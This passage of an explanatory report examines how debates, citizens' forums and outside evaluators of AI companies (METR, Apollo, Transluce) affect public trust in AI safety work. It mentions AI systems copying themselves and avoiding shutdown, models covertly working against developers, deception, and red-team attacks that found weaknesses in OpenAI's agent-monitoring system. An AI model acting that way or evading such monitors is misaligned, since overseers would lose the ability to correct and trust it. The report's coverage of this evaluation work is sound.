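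There is little data from later debates to compare with the Munk votes. Before a University of British Columbia debate in Kelowna in early 2026, about 40% of the audience said AI would enhance the human experience, 18% said it would diminish it, and the rest were unsure. Castanet's *Debaters, audience test AI's influence on the human experience* reports no second vote. When the organizers asked the audience for one word to describe their feelings about AI, the most common answer was "scary", though some of the people who chose it may well have expected AI to improve their lives.

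At a Berkeley conference in June 2026, nine people challenged Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, on the claim that AI will probably kill everyone. The audience voted only on when the next challenger should take over (Shapira 2026, *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*). The November 2025 Doom Debates event *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* is more relevant to trust in proposals because it was about a ban on superintelligence. Votes before and after that debate would have shown whether people became more willing to support a ban, but the show notes don't mention any.

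### Eight weeks of argument barely moved the forecasters

One evening may be too short to change minds. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gave 22 people eight weeks to argue about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, meaning that opponents must state each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. The institute released the report in 2024, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

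Eleven of the participants were skeptics, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars, usually no more than two years ahead. The other eleven were worried about AI and had studied its risks. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of this second group.

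The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent 31. The skeptics read essays arguing for concern and questioned outside experts. Both groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. During the calls they summarized each other's views and tried to find questions whose answers would bring them closer together.

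The skeptics and the worried group hardly changed their estimates. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues counted extinction and unrecoverable collapse as existential catastrophes. The worried group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end.

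Even this small change had little to do with the arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who only corrected a typo.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. At the end, everyone listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing every human as a reason for doubt, and the difficulty of making AI pursue the goals people intend as a reason for worry. Critics of the deficit model would not be surprised that people can understand an argument and still reject it.

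In other fields, scientists who work with their opponents also report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had tried it said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was too complicated for a simple answer.

### What the forecasters disagreed about

Little of the disagreement was about the next few years. One of the most useful questions was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The second figure is an average over both possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each was.

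The two groups agreed that AI would probably exceed human performance in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median estimates of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The worried group saw a 40% chance of a disaster such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery over the next thousand years, compared with 30% for the skeptics.

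Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to assumptions that go beyond AI. The skeptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group looked to the history of other animals, many of which died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems.

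Later events count somewhat against the assumption of slow change. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This one miss is a reason to trust the superforecasters' sense of timing less, though it does not show that they are wrong about extinction. The skeptics had said that real demonstrations would shift their views, and the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is closer to such a demonstration than anything they could have seen in 2023. The institute could learn a lot by asking the same people again.

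A debate can be useful to people who propose safety rules even if it doesn't close the gap in estimates. Many of the skeptics thought their own low estimates were still worryingly high. One wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were "too damn high". If many skeptics feel this way, advocates might win their support for independent testing without persuading them that extinction is likely.

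### Does a debate misrepresent expert opinion?

Giving each side of a debate two speakers and equal time may make experts seem evenly divided. Critics call this false balance when the experts mostly agree, and the best-known example is climate change. In 2004, Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff reported on a sample of articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming, which most climate scientists accepted, and the view that natural changes alone explained it.

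Experiments suggest that such coverage misleads readers. In 2017 John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker found that people who read an article giving climate scientists and contrarians an equal voice underestimated how much scientists agree. The effect was larger among strong supporters of free markets. Megan Imundo and David Rapp found a similar effect in 2022, and found that telling readers where the weight of the evidence lay reduced it.

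Telling people how many experts agree may not be enough, however. In experiments that Derek Koehler published in 2016, all participants saw how many economists had taken each side of a question. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side were less able to distinguish questions on which economists mostly agreed from questions that divided them. The opposing comments seem to have influenced them more than the numbers did. An organizer who opens an AI debate by reading out a survey of experts might still leave the audience with the wrong impression of how much experts agree.

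Defenders of AI debates can reply that experts really are divided, so the organizers of the debate between Bengio and LeCun were presenting a real scientific dispute. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question close to the one Kestin and Soares used. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Field also found that AI experts disagree about how serious the danger is. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, while LeCun compared the danger to that of an asteroid strike.

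This is a good answer for the Munk Debate, but not for every motion. At least half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5% or more. A debate about whether there is any danger worth preparing for would therefore make the dismissive view look more common than it was, and one about whether superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone would do the same for Soares's view.

An event with one main speaker can mislead people too. Soares is far more pessimistic than the median researcher, and the Harvard audience heard the other side from a moderator, who had no reason to defend it as hard as LeCun would. Organizers could instead invite three researchers, with low, middling and high estimates of the risk. The audience would then see that many experts are neither dismissive nor certain of doom.

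### What a debate could do for trust

Persuading people is different from winning their trust. One person might leave a talk like the one at Harvard thinking extinction more likely, but dislike how the speaker dodged a question and ignore the speaker's advice about laws. Another might leave a debate no more worried than before, yet decide that Bengio is careful and honest enough to help run a testing agency. A survey that measured only beliefs about the risk would count the talk as a success and the debate as a failure.

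The closest thing to evidence on trust comes from the forecasters. At the end of the eight weeks, seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the worried group, and one was dissatisfied. Of the worried participants, six were satisfied with the skeptics and three were not. So people can remain hundreds of times apart in their estimates and still mostly think well of each other. But being satisfied with someone in a project is weaker than being willing to rely on them. The institute also paid the participants, moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative, and there was no survey at the start to compare with. Few people outside citizens' panels will spend eight weeks discussing AI with strangers.

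Trust also seems to affect persuasion. In both groups, participants expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind by someone whose reasoning you trust suggests that important new evidence has appeared. If so, a well-known skeptic who conceded a point on stage might influence other skeptics more than another hour of argument from Bengio would.

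A debate can help build trust by showing how speakers treat objections. In 1999, Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of earlier experiments and found that messages were more persuasive and more credible when they raised and answered objections than when they left them out. Raising objections without answering them made messages less persuasive. An advocate for independent testing would therefore do well to raise its worst weakness, such as a company's power to limit what testers see, and explain how a rule could address it.

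Concessions may also build trust. Jonah Koetke and colleagues reported in 2024 that people trusted scientists more when they saw them as intellectually humble, or willing to admit the limits of what they know. At the Kelowna debate, the philosopher Madeleine Ransom showed listeners that she had heard the other side by accepting that AI might create more jobs, but she doubted that companies would preserve the junior positions in which people learn judgment.

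Debating for votes discourages this kind of honesty, because a Munk debater who admits that an opponent is right may lose the vote. The forecasters were asked to say what would change their minds, and debate organizers could ask for something similar. Each speaker would state the opponent's best argument to the opponent's satisfaction, then name a finding that would make the speaker more or less worried about AI risk.

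Researchers would have to ask about trust directly to show that a debate builds it. They could recruit people who want to attend and randomly assign them to a talk, a debate or a waiting list. Before and after the events, everyone would say how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much they would rely on each speaker's advice, and whether they would rely on a specific proposal, such as testing by an outside body with the power to delay a release. The researchers should ask again three months later, because the effect of an impressive speaker may fade.

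Researchers should also test whether the trust is deserved. In one version of the debate, a speaker could answer the hardest questions and admit what nobody knows. In another, the same speaker could evade the questions and overstate the evidence, and the researchers would correct the record afterward. If audiences trusted the speaker equally in both versions, the debate would be building trust in confident speakers whether or not they deserved it.

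## What happens when citizens weigh the rules for AI themselves?

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the public had "virtually no input" into the AI revolution, Common Dreams reported. He was speaking in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, which he headlined with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The event was a meeting of speakers, including politicians, researchers and people from the industry, rather than a group of citizens drawn by lot to represent the country.

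Citizens can weigh the rules for AI in a deliberative forum, where a group usually chosen by lot studies an issue, questions experts and gives recommendations. Members have much more time than the audience at a talk or debate, and they reach their own conclusions. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that involving the public like this could restore lost confidence in the companies and governments that control AI. Rose works for IBM, which sells AI, but many people with no commercial interest in AI share this hope.

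### How a forum works, and how organizers can rig it

Organizers start by inviting people at random. For a Belgian panel on AI in 2024, they sent letters to 16,200 addresses, and 1,170 people volunteered, according to *A citizens' view of artificial intelligence within the EU* (Missions Publiques, 2024). The organizers then chose 60 volunteers with a mix of regions, ages, languages and backgrounds, and paid them 320 euros each. Random selection should earn trust because nobody picks the members for their opinions. But only 7% of the people invited had volunteered, and they were probably more curious about AI than their neighbors, which is harder to correct for than age or education.

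The members then receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Outside reviewers should check that people on either side would accept it as fair. How organizers phrase the question matters as much as the briefing. If they ask citizens how their country should develop AI, few will answer that it should not build the most powerful systems.

Next, the members talk in small groups, where they can hear how people unlike themselves reason. A moderator keeps the loudest person from taking over, but can also cut off an awkward remark. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses software that queues speakers and prompts quiet people to talk.

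Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts. This lets citizens test them and see where the experts disagree with each other. It works badly if the organizers invite three engineers from AI companies and no critic.

The last step depends on the kind of forum. In a deliberative poll, a method that James Fishkin of Stanford developed in the late 1980s, participants answer the same survey at the beginning and the end, and they don't need to agree. Democracy Technologies says more than 50 countries and jurisdictions have used it. Members of a citizens' assembly or panel instead write a joint report and vote on it. In either case, the sponsor can ignore the result. A survey protects people from group pressure, but the organizers write the questions. A joint report lets citizens choose their own words, though a facilitator who wants agreement may understate their disagreements.

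### Meta's forum changed few opinions about chatbots

In October 2023 Meta and Stanford held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed the question online over a weekend. A control group of 1,108 volunteers answered both surveys but did not join the discussions.

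People liked AI slightly more after the weekend. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States, from 66% to 75% in Spain, and by four to five points in Brazil and Germany. Participants also rated 36 statements about chatbots from 0 to 10. Compared with the control group, Americans changed their ratings significantly on four of these and Spaniards on eleven. Chance alone would produce about two such changes per country, so the weekend had little effect on American opinion.

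The clearest changes concerned consent. Americans and Brazilians became more opposed to letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user, by 0.6 and 1.1 points more than the control group, respectively. They also became more willing to allow it if users knew and could delete their history. Participants had learned to judge the same practice differently depending on its safeguards, which is useful to anyone proposing rules. But the survey covered chatbots and AI in general, and did not show whether people trusted Meta more.

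In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) promised on Meta's behalf to publish the results and hold more forums, and Meta did both. It is harder to tell whether the forum influenced Meta's products. Before the discussions, participants in all four countries favored limiting chatbots to friendly companionship and ruling out romantic relationships, with average ratings from 7.4 to 8.2. The weekend of discussions changed these ratings by less than half a point relative to the control group. Yet in August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that had allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations even with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage. The forum had not asked specifically about children, but participants could reasonably have wondered whether anyone at Meta had read their advice.

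### Belgian citizens came to trust AI, but not their governments

The 60 Belgians met for three weekends between February and April 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. They watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, discussed subjects such as work, health and defense, and approved nine key messages almost unanimously. Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the panel, reports the participants' average answers on a five-point scale from before and after the panel.

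| Statement or question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the Belgian federal government | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Members' trust in AI rose by more than a full point, a large increase on such a short scale. They also became more willing to rely on citizens like themselves, but their trust in the institutions that would write and enforce rules for AI barely changed. There was no control group, and nobody asked the members whether they trusted a particular safety proposal.

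Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended all three weekends as observers, think the organizers steered the panel. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they report that members saw the demonstrations before getting a proper explanation of AI, and that the experts mostly presented its benefits. The more than 40 experts included nobody from trade unions or digital rights groups. When a participant asked why a discussion of AI in war had left out Israel's use of it, a moderator interrupted and called on somebody else. The organizers told Petit and Oleart that early discussions had been too critical of AI, and changed the experts for the final weekend to "re-balance" the discussions.

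A Microsoft employee also sat on the oversight committee, and two more were among the speakers and experts whom the organizers consulted. None of this proves that the Belgians were wrong to trust AI more. But if organizers bring in new experts because citizens seem too negative, the final survey reflects the organizers' choices as well as the citizens' judgment.

Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", which means using citizens to make an existing policy look democratic. They argue that the panel's conclusions closely matched what the EU already wanted, especially investment and a lead in the global race. The organizers' own press release, the Belgian EU Presidency's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, counts somewhat against this because it acknowledges some differences between the citizens' concerns and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. However,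 the panel could do nothing about those differences, because EU negotiators had agreed on the act two months before the panel's first weekend. The Belgian foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, promised only that the citizens' vision would inspire and inform policy.

### The British panel and later forums

Britain's People's Panel on AI was much smaller, with 11 members. A nonprofit called Connected by Data recruited them to follow the AI Fringe, a week of public talks on the same theme as the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The panel made seven recommendations, including a global body for AI with citizens among its members, and training for workers whose jobs would change. A survey of 11 people could not have shown a reliable change in trust. The government had not commissioned the panel, so it was not obliged to reply.

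The Swiss technical university EPFL held a longer citizens' assembly in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland spent four days writing 20 proposals. Like the Belgians, they ended with a more favorable view of AI, but they also asked for new legislation and an independent body to audit whether AI providers and users followed good practice. So people can come to view AI more favorably and still want oversight, which should reassure safety advocates who fear that any increase in trust in AI sets them back.

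EPFL did ask about trust, but at the wrong times to measure a change. Before the assembly, it surveyed 734 residents, most of whom did not take part. Of those surveyed, 57% had high trust in universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies and under 2% for social media companies. Afterward, 39 of the 40 members rated the organizers' neutrality and gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11.

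That is an excellent score, but EPFL had a stake in the subject. It builds AI itself, it helped pay for the assembly, and one of its professors was a principal speaker on both of the first two days. One of the 20 proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as an example of a recipient. The citizens may have had good reasons for this, since they lived nearby and already trusted universities. Still, if participants in an assembly hosted by Meta had asked the government to fund Meta, few people would have accepted their judgment that Meta had been neutral.

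In the same month, Stanford held a deliberative poll on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 participants in the United States and India were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of letting them handle medical or financial matters. They became more open to the riskier uses if, for example, a person had to approve the agent's final action. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Fishkin describes the forum as "building trust", but the announcement doesn't include measurements of trust before and after the forum. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) summarizes the findings and calls for more consultation, but doesn't name anything Meta changed as a result.

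The European Commission has also held a forum that covered AI among other subjects. Over three months, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries drew up 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, much as the Belgian ministry had said of its panel.

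### Anthropic let the public write rules for a model

Companies can also ask the public how a model should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a list of principles that the model uses to criticize and revise its own answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write an alternative. Participants voted online on statements, such as that AI should always tell the truth, and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

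The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a public constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's version, but it put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained a small model on each. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

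This experiment collected opinions more than it encouraged deliberation, since the participants had no briefing, experts or small groups. The researchers tested how the models behaved but did not ask whether anyone trusted Anthropic more. In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of Claude 3 and credited the public exercise. This was one principle out of dozens, a modest influence but more than most forums can demonstrate. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced that constitution with a much longer document, which its own staff had written with comments from outside experts.

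In 2023 OpenAI also gave grants to ten teams working on ways to involve the public in setting rules for AI. One team used GPT-4 to turn points of agreement from large online discussions into draft policy clauses, which experts and the public then revised before a final vote (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*). In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers, compared their views with its published rules for its models, and changed some of the rules. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a later round of questions about how far people would trust AI agents.

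All this input was about how a finished model should talk and act. No company has let the public vote on whether to train the next one.

### In "GM Nation?", opposition hardened

Participants in the AI forums tended to like AI more by the end. Britain had the opposite experience in 2003, when the government sponsored "GM Nation?", a national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. An independent board ran it over six weeks that summer, with hundreds of local meetings open to anyone. About 37,000 people filled in feedback forms, and more than half of them said they did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances.

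Because open meetings attract people with strong views, the board also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the issue and put them in ten discussion groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and members read and investigated on their own in between. Members began less hostile than the people at the open meetings. By the second meeting they saw more merit in some uses of GM, such as medicine and help for poor countries, but they had become more worried about the risks and more convinced that nobody knew the long-term effects. The board concluded that the more people engaged with GM, the harder their attitudes became. It also found widespread distrust of the government and of the companies that sold the seeds.

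Critics disputed this conclusion at once. The psychologists Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend argued in *Nature* that flaws in the debate's design undermined its results. Tom Horlick-Jones and colleagues, who evaluated the debate independently, also thought it had exaggerated the strength of public opposition. A survey of 1,363 people from about the same time supports them. Roughly a third opposed GM food, fewer than one in six supported it, and about four in ten took neither side.

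That survey gives a more accurate picture of British opinion, but it cannot show whether learning hardens opinion, because none of its respondents had spent two weeks learning about GM, as the 77 had. The 77 were a small sample without a control group, and they did their reading in the middle of a noisy national argument. A supporter of the deficit model could say that newspapers and campaigners had misled them. A critic of the model could reply that they had correctly learned that scientists were uncertain about long-term effects and that the companies had more to gain than shoppers did. The groups' growing interest in medical uses supports the critic's interpretation, because people who had merely absorbed a scare would probably have turned against all uses of GM.

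The questions organizers asked may explain much of the difference from the AI forums. "GM Nation?" asked whether Britain should grow the crops at all, while Meta asked how chatbots should behave and the Belgian organizers asked what Europe should focus on as AI developed. Benefits also matter. Shoppers in 2003 could see little advantage in a modified beet, whereas the share of participants in Meta's forum who had used a chatbot rose by between 7 and 12 points between the two surveys. A forum that asked citizens whether companies should build superintelligence might therefore go more like "GM Nation?" than like Meta's weekend, and that would not be a failure for people who propose a slowdown.

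In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize in principle, with conditions, and refused beet and oilseed rape because field trials had shown that growing them harmed wildlife. Many participants had suspected that ministers would do as they liked. Bayer, which made the maize, withdrew it within weeks and blamed the conditions, so it never reached British farms either.

### Why should anyone else trust forty strangers?

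Citizens' assemblies are too small to measure public opinion well. In a group of 40, four people changing their minds moves the result by ten percentage points. Assemblies are better for finding out which arguments survive questioning and which safeguards people ask for when they have had time to think. Deliberative polls are large enough to measure opinion, but they also rely on volunteers, who may not represent the public. Meta's pollster first interviewed more than 16,000 people, and 9% of them took part in the weekend.

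Company sponsorship is a more serious problem because it influences what citizens get to discuss. The practice is common, and *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can run a fair forum on a question that poses no risk to its business. Meta's forums have covered how chatbots should behave, personalized agents and devices such as smart glasses (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *AI Wearables*). People who distrust AI executives are likely to notice that these forums did not cover whether an outside evaluator should be able to stop a release. Forums can address other kinds of questions, as the Stanford lab showed in October 2025 when it asked 254 people about the provisions of Colorado's law on automated decisions (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*).

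Few sponsors promise to do what citizens recommend, and one good reason is that nobody elected the 60 Belgians and voters cannot remove them. But a sponsor can promise to answer each recommendation publicly, with reasons for any it rejects, and can hold the forum before the decision. A British commission on AI in healthcare had the public's views before it decided. The medicines regulator, MHRA (2026), published the results of its public sessions in June, before the commission wrote its recommendations. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* suggests giving citizens a regular part in reviewing AI summits and scientific reports, so that governments would expect to hear from them.

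The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that a forum requires the millions of people outside it to defer blindly to a few strangers who have changed their minds for reasons nobody else has heard. If she is right, a forum cannot give everyone else the say that Sanders wanted. The objection is strong when a forum makes the decision, but weaker when it advises voters, who already rely on doctors, judges and newspapers for things they cannot check.

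The best evidence that such trust can spread comes from outside AI. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 citizens chosen by lot to design a new voting system, then put their design to a referendum, where it won 57.7% of the vote, just short of the 60% it needed. Fred Cutler and colleagues surveyed voters during the campaign and found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. Some voters, especially those who distrusted politicians, knew little about the voting system itself but liked that ordinary people had designed it. Many Americans are in a similar position on AI, since they want rules but trust neither the companies nor the parties to write them.

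But the effect depended on people having heard of the assembly, and it may not have lasted. In a second referendum four years later, the same proposal won only 39% of the vote. The Belgian organizers invited journalists to every weekend of their panel on AI, but very few came.

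## Does openness about safety work make people trust it more?

Most people will never sit on a citizens' panel about AI or see the inside of an AI company, so they depend on what the companies publish and what outside examiners report. Many people in AI safety hope that the public will trust safety work more if companies disclose more about it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill would question that goal.

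In the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures and later work, O'Neill argued that we should want well-placed trust, which means trusting people who deserve it and distrusting those who don't. More trust is no improvement if it goes to people who are dishonest or incompetent. To place trust well, we have to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, and disclosure helps only if outsiders can use it to make that judgment. O'Neill also warned that people may write more evasively if they expect everything they write to become public.

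In 2012 a Royal Society working group that included O'Neill asked scientists for "intelligent openness", meaning that other people should be able to find, understand, assess and use the information. AI companies often make assessment the hardest of these. To assess a company's claim that its model passed a safety test, an outsider needs to know how hard the testers tried to make it fail.

### Candor can cost support and still protect trust

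The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested the effects of plain disclosure in a 2021 article in *PNAS*. More than 13,000 Americans and Danes read messages about a COVID-19 vaccine that were either vague or plainly described its good or bad features. People who read a plain account of the vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it, but they trusted the health authorities more and were less inclined to believe conspiracy theories than people who read vague reassurance. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated.

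Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust even less. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments in *PNAS* with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They showed people figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but it lowered their trust in the numbers and the source only slightly. Most of the drop came when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of as a numerical range.

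An AI company that admits a weakness in its safeguards should therefore expect some people to turn against its plans, and it would do better to give a range than to say that nobody can be sure. However, none of these messages came from a company that three quarters of the public distrusts. When a distrusted executive admits a fault, listeners may admire the honesty or take the admission as proof of what they already suspected.

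### METR sees far more at Anthropic than it can publish

In his September 2026 essay on pacing AI, Amodei promised stronger outside assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that, as a first result, the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio,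 a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic had not offered such terms from the start. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The companies also choose their own reviewers. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies have given it access to models and credits for using them, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* points out. Some critics add that evaluators and developers belong to the same network of people, a concern that a rule against payment would not address.

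METR disagrees with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the second version.

A separate project, which began before the embedded team arrived, gave Anthropic much more control over publication. For about 11 weeks, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and agree on rules. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff who worked on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Van der Bles and colleagues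 found that numerical ranges of this kind did little harm to trust.

The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR interviewed about 15 key employees, saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its broadest conclusions and to disclose that they depended on evidence nobody else could see. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

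Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued for a better approach, "evidence transparency", in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could read the evidence and reach their own conclusions on the difficult scientific questions. They could also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, which they cannot do if both publish only a verdict. This is close to O'Neill's idea of disclosure that people can assess.

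Cotra's example is the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which METR published in August. The investigators explained their methods, and Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as they could. They also admitted that they had handed much of the analysis to AI agents with much worse judgment than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites that admission and the team's six days on site to argue that the study was incomplete. As with the vaccine, candor about the drawbacks probably made some readers less willing to accept the result, but it also let readers judge how much to rely on it.

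### OpenAI's assessors have less access than Altman promised

Altman also promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

The four firms have quite different tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which are supposed to detect behavior such as deception. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug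 training, and will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

The table compares the terms for METR's embedded team at Anthropic with those for Apollo and Transluce, which have described their terms at OpenAI in the most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
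| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Needs OpenAI's involvement to interview staff who are not pre-approved | OpenAI decides on each request and approves Transluce's staff |
| Main limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Redactions of confidential information; statements by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Redactions of non-public information; nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

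The rule about internal models is especially restrictive because a company's most capable systems may be used internally for months before release. Transluce will study at least one such model, and its complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will read only about released models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

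Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, who can tell assessors what prepared documents leave out. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, doubts that an investigation is independent if the company has the final say on much of what the investigators examine. thezvi notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

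Limited access can still be useful. In October METR reported that one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that too little access, information or time can make an evaluation less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so a company can call almost any arrangement appropriate.

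The best feature of the OpenAI pilots is that the assessors can describe the restrictions on their work. Transluce will report what it asked to see and whether OpenAI agreed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the rights to disclose such restrictions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. They let readers see when a reassuring conclusion rests on a small part of the system, although the public still can't check the missing evidence.

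### OpenAI dismissed three researchers who worked with evaluators

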